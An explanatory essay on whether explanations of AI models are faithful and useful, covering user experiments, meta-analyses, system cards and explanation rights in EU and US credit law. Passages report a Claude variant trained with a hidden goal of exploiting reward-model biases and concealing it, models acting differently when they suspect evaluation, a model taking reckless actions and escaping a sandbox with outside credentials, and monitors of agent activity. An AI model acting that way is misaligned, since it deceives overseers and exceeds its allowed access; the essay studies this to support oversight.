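Predicting a model's new decisions is a better test than matching a published explanation. *Pando* drew its rules at random, so no agent could have memorised them, and checked predictions against the models' decisions. If an explanation improves predictions beyond what the examples alone allow, it contains information about how the model behaves on cases of that kind.

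An explanation that predicts a model's answers may still misdescribe how the model works. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would help a reader predict its answers to simple sums almost perfectly, because the school method and Claude's own method usually give the same result. An experimenter could tell the two methods apart by intervening in the model to change the sum of the last digits from 15 to 3. The school method would then have nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. With the two paths that Anthropic found, the answer should be the number closest to 92 that ends in 3, which is 93.

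Prediction tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model departs from its stated rule in one case out of 1,000, a random sample of 90 cases will contain no exception about 91% of the time.

In an Anthropic study of a version of Claude with a hidden goal, internal tools did reveal something that the model would not. Training had led the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and had discouraged it from disclosing this. The researchers found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. The model had a habit of following a poem with an unrequested rhyme about having written it, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability that it would begin such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew about the goal and could look for related features, whereas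 the agents in *Pando* had to discover the rule themselves.

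## Experiments with people who use explanations

A correct explanation of a model may not help the doctor or judge who receives it. To test whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to use the same model with or without explanations, then compare how well the two groups do.

Experiments often give different results depending on what the researchers measure. They can ask people to predict the model's output, which tests how well people understand the model, or include cases that the model gets wrong and see whether people notice. They can also check people's final decisions against the right answers, or ask people how much they trust the model. Someone who can predict a model's estimate of an apartment's price may still not know what the apartment is worth, and someone who trusts a model more may make worse decisions with it.

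### Guessing the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured all four outcomes in experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

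The first experiment had 1,250 participants. About 250 were in each of the four groups with a model, and another 250 had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each one, and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

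Understanding the small model did not lead people to use it better. Their estimates were as far from its predictions as other people's estimates were from those of the eight-input model with hidden weights, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model they were given. People did say they were more confident in the small, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

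To test whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't, even though the weights showed why it was too high. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread among participants. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 750 new people, with prices closer to the American average, the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations.

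In both experiments, people who had any of the models made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms than people who had none, because the model's prediction raised their estimates.

The third experiment changed the order of events. The 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

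weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The small, visible model and the large, hidden one had about the same influence on people. People who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better in this experiment than in the earlier ones, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

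The last experiment tested this idea by adding a note to unusual apartments for some participants. Among those who didn't get the note, people who saw the model's weights again corrected it less than people who didn't see them. The note almost eliminated this difference. The weights seem to have given people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public who were paid a few dollars to check predictions one at a time. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule, however, examined the model itself before anyone used it on patients. The experiments are evidence against relying on visible weights to catch mistakes case by case, but they provide little evidence about whether an expert with time to study a model can find a fault in it.

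### Can a person and a model do better together?

If a model is more accurate than people, an explanation could improve their decisions merely by persuading them to agree with the model, and they could do just as well by copying its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that this could account for much of the published evidence in favour of explanations. They collected earlier experiments in which people had done better with an explained model than alone, and compared the results with the accuracy of the model alone.

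| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting dangerously low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

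The last row comes from the apartment experiments. In every case, people improved with the model's help but would have done even better by always using its output.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. The explanations supported either the model's answer alone or its top two answers, and an adaptive version added the second answer only when the model's confidence was low. Some explanations came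 from the model and some from human experts.

On all three tasks, people and the model together did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the model's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right, so people did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

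The overall accuracy of a person working with a model is

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × c

where p is how often the model is right, r is how often the person decides correctly when the model is right, and c is how often the person decides correctly when it is wrong. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and that without explanations r is 92.5% and c is 50%. The person is then right 84% of the time, which is better than the model. If explanations make her more inclined to agree, r might rise to 95% and c fall to 40%. Her accuracy is still 84%, although she now overlooks more of the model's mistakes. An experimenter who measured only her accuracy would conclude that the explanations had done nothing.

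### Clinicians with a biased model

A person who has to catch a model's mistakes needs a high c, and hospitals would like explanations to provide it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without a model, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also receive explanations, in the form of heat maps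 on the chest X-rays, and 231 to receive none.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without a model |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the lost accuracy. With the standard model, explanations added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

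These participants were much closer to real users than the people who priced apartments, though they judged written cases and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The biased models were also worse than most that a hospital would buy. But a clinician most needs an explanation when a model has an undetected fault, which is the situation the experiment imitated.

Doctors can ask a chatbot for its reasons and argue with them, which they can't do with a heat map. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use a language model. The median score was 76% with the language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model by itself scored 16 points higher than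 the physicians who didn't have it. The trial did not compare the chatbot with and without its reasons, so it didn't isolate the effect of explanations. But physicians with access to a model that could explain its answers still scored well below the model itself.

### Hundreds of experiments combined

Any one of these experiments might be unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which reported 370 results between them. To put accuracy, speed and other measures on a single scale, they used Hedges' g:

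g = J × (average with the AI − average of the comparison) / s

Here s is the spread of individual scores and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If people average 60 points alone, they average 65 with a model, and s is 10, then g is about 0.5.

People with AI did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a g of −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07).

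Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that gave explanations and those that didn't, and suggested that researchers put less effort into this question. The results depended more on whether people or the AI did better alone, and on the type of task. When people were better, combining them with the AI beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also lost accuracy in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results. In tasks where people created something, such as a text, there was a small gain that could be due to chance.

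Nearly all of the AI systems in that analysis predated modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is less certain than one would expect from 420 papers, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI by itself.

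Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it didn't (p = 0.002). They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, but this result would survive a standard correction for 25 tests. The larger concern is that the comparison is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't establish causes. They also report no such link in the stricter comparison, which sets the person and AI together against whichever does better alone.

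AI agents did almost all of the searching for papers and extracting of results, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system from a different company agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. They attributed the disagreements to papers the second system couldn't open. Errors in this process probably wouldn't reverse the overall pattern, since it matches the earlier analysis, but they matter more for a finding about one feature of the experiments.

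If explanations from language models do help people, it may be because the explanations contain information about the task. A chatbot explaining why it recommends one diagnosis over another may mention a drug interaction the doctor had forgotten. She can look it up and correct her decision even if the interaction had no part in how the model reached its answer, so her better decision would not be evidence that she understands the model.

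### Poor explanations or the wrong tasks?

Researchers disappointed by these results often reply that the explanations were bad. Sarah Jabbour takes this view of her own experiment, saying in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that there was "still a lot to be done to develop better explanation tools". Bansal and colleagues found in a small trial before their main experiment that participants were confused when the highlighted words didn't seem to match the model's behaviour, and wanted better explanations. Heat maps also have known faults, so it is not very surprising that they didn't help clinicians notice bias.

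Some of the explanations that failed to improve people's decisions were very good. In the apartment experiments, the explanation was the model's complete formula, so it was perfectly faithful. Bansal and colleagues included explanations written by human experts, which were presumably easy to follow. An explanation that is both faithful and clear might still help, but neither quality was enough on its own.

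The choice of tasks is a better reason to doubt that these results apply generally. Bansal and colleagues point out that when a model is far more accurate than people, its mistakes may be mostly ones that people would make too, which leaves them little to correct. They avoided this problem and explanations still didn't help, but people could easily do their tasks unaided. Anyone can read a beer review and decide whether the writer liked the beer, so highlighting a few words adds little. From an explanation of a model that analyzes genetic data, a scientist might learn something she could not have seen for herself.

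The note about unusual apartments is the clearest case of a redesign that worked, and it helped by showing people where to look. But a program can flag an unusual apartment by comparing it with past sales, without explaining how the model calculates a price. Showing a model's confidence doesn't explain how the model works either, and it did as well as explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Experiments meant to show that explanations help should compare them with simple aids like these.

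The experiments contradict the common assumption that people will make better decisions if they can see a model's reasons, but they don't establish that no explanation could help. Defenders of explanations can blame every failure on a poor explanation, so that reply is worth little unless they say in advance which explanation should help whom, and with what.

### Why the results don't carry over

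A hospital that tests a published model on the developer's X-rays will get the same score as the developer, regardless of who runs the test. If the hospital's own patients are different, it can measure the model's accuracy on their images in an afternoon. The effect of an explanation also depends on the people who read it, the task, the screen they see and how often the model is right.

The effect of explanations on a person's accuracy depends on how accurate the model is, even if people respond to the explanations in exactly the same way. The explanations that raised r from 92.5% to 95% and lowered c from 50% to 40% made no difference with a model that was right 80% of the time. The same changes would raise the person's accuracy by about 2 points with a model that is right 95% of the time, and lower it by almost 4 points with one that is right half the time. An experiment with a good model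 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen with a bad one.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which results differed by task even though the model was right 73% of the time on each. The participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to leave the decision to it. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the model, better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the model.

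In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants. Researchers often recruit from these platforms because it is cheap and easy, so their results may understate what specialists would gain, or miss mistakes that only specialists make.

Repeating an experiment for every audience, task and model is possible in principle but would be slow. Jabbour and colleagues took from April 2022 to January 2023 to survey clinicians about three diagnoses. A company can replace its model in less time than that, and the results may not apply to the new model.

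### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The experiments above tested whether explanations help people use a model. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn something from a model and then manage without it. It used AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero plays far better than any human, so it may have learned things about chess that no person knows.

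The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They found candidates by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with ones it considered and rejected, looking for a direction that consistently separated the two. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and new if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between people.

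The researchers taught the concepts through puzzles, without describing them in words. Each puzzle was a board position where AlphaZero's move illustrated a concept. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

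| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, some of them a great deal. But if the puzzles were spread evenly over the three stages, these percentages amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. There was also no comparison group, so the later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the kind of position. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Schut and colleagues also describe a case where the teaching failed. In the journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right.

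The AlphaZero study with chess grandmasters is the clearest attempt so far to teach people something a model had learned and they had not. In most user studies, participants can score well by agreeing with the model's advice, but here the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves in new puzzles themselves. They were also exceptionally well prepared to learn from the puzzles, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from them.

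Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He calls this the "dystopia of future science", since physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. His forecast comes from an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* and isn't based on an experiment. Krenn also thinks that tools, perhaps based on AI too, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

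Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, hopes such teaching will let people keep some of that understanding. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to tell how completely. That is enough to win a game of chess, but a physicist who had learned to predict a network's answers in the same way would still have to explain to her colleagues why they were right. Science also has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, where a student can try a move and see at once whether a much stronger player agrees.

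## Explanations in deployed systems and in law

Organisations that use models decide who gets to see explanations of them. When researchers first asked about this, for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2019), most of the organisations they studied used explanations to help engineers debug models, and few showed them to the people affected by the models. This finding came from interviews with people who could describe how organisations already used explanations, about a third of them at non-profits. The paper also drew on about twenty interviews with data scientists who didn't yet use explanation methods, led by Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation software, to find out what they hoped to do with them.

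A misleading explanation can do more harm to a refused loan applicant than to an engineer debugging a model. An engineer who follows a misleading heat map can retrain the model, see that nothing has improved and try something else. The applicant can't test her explanation this way, so she is less likely to discover that it was wrong.

### Practitioners in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on those interviews, although they predate modern chatbots. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers and product owners at media organisations in several countries, cites them for the claim that engineers mainly use explanations to debug and develop models. It also cites later research which found that data scientists often overtrusted and misused explanation tools, and that engineers needed different explanations depending on their background and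 task.

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, of whom 34 used post-hoc explanation methods and nine used only transparent models. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some of those nine replied that the model was interpretable in itself. Only nine of the 43 respondents came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies do.

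*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) studied how explainability conflicts with accuracy and compliance, using 20 interviews conducted from April to November 2025. The researchers note that similar studies often stop finding new themes after 9 to 17 interviews. Twenty interviews are therefore probably enough to learn what kinds of conflict people encounter, but far too few to estimate how many banks encounter them.

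Barclays has tried a newer use of explanations, monitoring its own AI. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) applies mechanistic interpretability to language models in finance. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research project at the bank that reads the internal activity of agents, programs in which a language model takes actions, and flags those about to do something risky. This isn't evidence that the bank relies on the system in daily business.

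Such a warning is a prediction, which makes it easier to check than most explanations. The bank can compare warnings with what the agents did or would have done. Suppose one action in 1,000 is risky, and the monitor flags 99% of risky actions and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it will flag 99 risky ones and 999 safe ones, so only about 9% of its warnings will be correct. The bank can measure these rates without knowing whether anyone has correctly described the activity the monitor reads.

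### Internal readings before a release

AI developers also examine their models' internal activity before release. They describe some of the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that they publish with new models. The examples here come from Anthropic, which chose the methods, ran them and decided what to publish.

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on activity about two thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients to find the features that influenced a particular action. The features they named included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such names are only hypotheses, so the guilt label doesn't show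 that the model feels guilt.

Another question was whether the model behaves well only because it classifies the situation as a test. A model might break a rule in 1% of test scenarios but would break it more often if it didn't classify them as tests. Evaluators can't see this in the transcripts unless the model writes that it may be in a test. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic looked for internal signs of this classification when the model hadn't written it down, then suppressed the corresponding activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

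If the model breaks the rule more often after this intervention, the 1% was probably too low. The researchers would also need to suppress unrelated activity for comparison, because any strong intervention can damage a model. If the behaviour doesn't change, the suspicion may not affect it, or the network may also represent the suspicion somewhere the researchers didn't suppress.

Two months later, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its researchers examined this tendency with interpretability analyses as well. They judged the model's behaviour slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview's, and Anthropic released the model.

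The November 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a better idea of how much weight such readings carry. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. By Miller's formula, the margin of error on the 3.1% is about 0.8 points, so chance can't explain the improvement.

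However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Help Net Security's account doesn't indicate how much each contributed to the rating, or whether an unfavourable internal reading could have stopped the release on its own.

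thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the low rating but not with how Anthropic reaches such judgements: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." That is harsh, but a threshold fixed in advance would answer the criticism. A developer could commit to delaying a release if, for example, suppressing signs of suspicion doubled the rate of rule-breaking.

Outsiders can check some of this. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. A centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the June system card and compared it with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The stated aim of its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* was to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were, without evaluating the models. An outside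 group would need access to the network itself to repeat an internal reading.

Anthropic expects to rely more on such readings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Another is that investigators of recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, want to know what led a model to act as it did.

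### A refused phone contract

The law gives some people affected by a model a right to an explanation. In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

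In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this phrase requires. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

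An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what information she would need. He listed her data, the formula, the value the formula assigned to each item of data, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

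The expert's idea resembles the prediction tests that researchers use on language models, because anyone could apply the stated formula to the other cases and check whether it gave the right scores. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the person to verify it. Lipton had raised much the same problem when he asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct.

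The Court of Justice decided that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to make clear which of her personal data it used, however complicated the calculation was. It also has to explain why the calculation behind the refusal gave a different result from the one it had sent her. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

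The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and its answer doesn't entitle CK to enough information to check the explanation herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law normally excluded access where trade secrets were at risk, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

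### The AI Act and its uncertain date

The GDPR rule doesn't cover a loan officer who reads a model's score and then makes a real decision of her own. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases by letting people affected by certain high-risk systems ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

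It isn't clear when Article 86 starts to apply to a lender. The original date was 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this type to December 2027. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the postponed rules are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it already applies. However, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, though a cautious lender would prepare explanations now.

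### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice with specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to machine learning in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau said in its announcement of the circular that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

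A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), deals with the sample form on which many lenders base their notices. A lender can't tick a reason on the form if it isn't the real one. The law firm Venable (2023) gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks, which should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references". The CFPB also warned that models may use data that applicants would not consider relevant to their finances.

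The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The 2023 circular appears to remain in place, since the National Consumer Law Center's library lists both but marks only the 2022 one as withdrawn. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a Circular 2026-03 from May 2026 with much the same content as the withdrawn one. Liput may have confused it with 2022-03 because the numbers are so similar, and lenders should look for the CFPB's own text before relying on the 2026 circular.

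Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB revised Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concerns notices of reasons. Under one of those changes, the regulation no longer treats a neutral rule as discriminatory merely because it harms one group more than another, but it still covers rules that a lender intentionally uses as a proxy for something like race. A critic can count refusals in each group fairly easily, but now also has to show why the lender used the rule.

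### One refusal under each set of rules

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, debts and where they shop, and automatically refuses anyone whose points total less than 60. An applicant gets 45. The model is transparent, so the lender knows exactly how it reached this total.

American law still gives lenders some choice about which reasons to report, because the official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways to select them. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

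| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Where she shops | 10 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 17 | 85 | 40 |

If the lender reports two reasons, comparing her with people who just passed gives debts and shopping, while comparing her with all applicants gives income and debts. She doesn't learn from the second notice that her shopping counted against her. Both notices follow an accepted method, and every reason in them is true. The lender could avoid the problem here by listing all three factors, but the commentary discourages listing more than four, and a model may have hundreds. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

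Under the GDPR, the lender would have to tell her that it used data about her shopping. It might add that she would have been accepted if she had no debts. Suppose an applicant without debts gets 30 points for that factor, which would bring her total to exactly 60. Suppose also that an applicant can get up to 25 points for shopping, and that using different shops would have been enough too. A lender that didn't want to discuss its use of shopping data could mention only the change in debts. A court might object, since the ruling refers to changes in the data "taken into account", which could mean all of it. The ruling leaves national courts to decide that.

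Listing every change to a single factor would not always solve the problem either. For the lender that refuses anyone with a low income or large debts, such a list would suggest to an applicant with both problems that nothing could help her, although correcting both would. In the United States, this lender could send her the same notice as a second lender that refuses only people with both problems, giving low income and large debts as the reasons. The notice would be accurate in both cases, but paying off her debts alone would help her only with the second lender.

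These difficulties arise even with models simple enough to read. If the lender used a neural network, nobody could look up the points for each factor. The lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution with Shapley values or another attribution method, and these methods often disagree. The notice could then be wrong about the reasons as well as incomplete.

### Better models or better-sounding reasons

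These duties arguably push companies towards transparent models. The CFPB warned in 2022 that some opaque models might make a lawful notice impossible, which gives lenders a reason to avoid them. A lender with a points system can calculate its reasons directly, while one with a neural network has to choose an attribution method and defend it to examiners. If Rudin is right that a transparent model is often just as accurate, the lender loses little by switching. The European ruling also gives companies some reason to simplify, because they must explain even a complicated calculation.

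The opposing view is that the duties reward plausible explanations. An applicant can judge whether a notice is clear and polite, but not whether it matches the model. "Equal weighting" sounds fair and easy to understand. CK had reason to doubt it only because the favourable score she received didn't fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score with the same explanation, she might have accepted it. A company that keeps its opaque model and improves the wording of its notices may therefore satisfy most applicants at little cost.

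Both effects are plausible, and finding out which is stronger would require comparing the models lenders used before and after such a duty took effect. Much probably depends on whether anyone with access to the model checks the notices. Liput advises lenders to document how they turn a model's outputs into reasons, so that reviewers can validate the process independently. A reviewer could also rerun a refused application with one or more inputs changed, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for finding out how a model responds. For the points system, three or four runs would be enough to show that shopping could have decided the case.

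European regulators and courts can demand the information they need for such a check, even if a company claims it is a trade secret. But someone usually has to complain first, and few people would go to court over a €10-a-month phone contract. CK went to court over one, and the Court of Justice clarified her rights more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled in her favour.

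## The research communities and symposia

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules supplied by specialists. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a fact about the patient, she could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Once it had reached a conclusion, she could type HOW to see which rules had led there. The explanations were faithful because the program displayed the same rules that it used.

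In 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which ones came from the program MYCIN. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The study tested MYCIN's performance but not its explanations. William Clancey, who tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, found that the explanations often stopped too early. For example, one rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The program could display the rule but not the reason, which is that the drug permanently stains developing teeth. The specialists knew this, but nobody had put it into the program, since the rule worked without it.

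Neural networks contain no explicit rules, so some researchers in the 1990s tried to extract rules from trained networks. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published one method, Trepan, in 1996. It ran a trained network on many made-up cases and grew a decision tree that imitated its answers. Researchers judged such trees partly by their fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity is as easy to calculate as accuracy, but both can hide important flaws. If 4% of pneumonia patients have asthma, a tree that ignores asthma can agree with the network on 96% of patients and still leave out the one pattern doctors would object to.

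### Workshops with different aims

Interest in interpretability revived in the 2010s, when neural networks began to outperform other methods at image and speech recognition. Researchers met mainly in workshops at two large conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, renamed NeurIPS in 2018).

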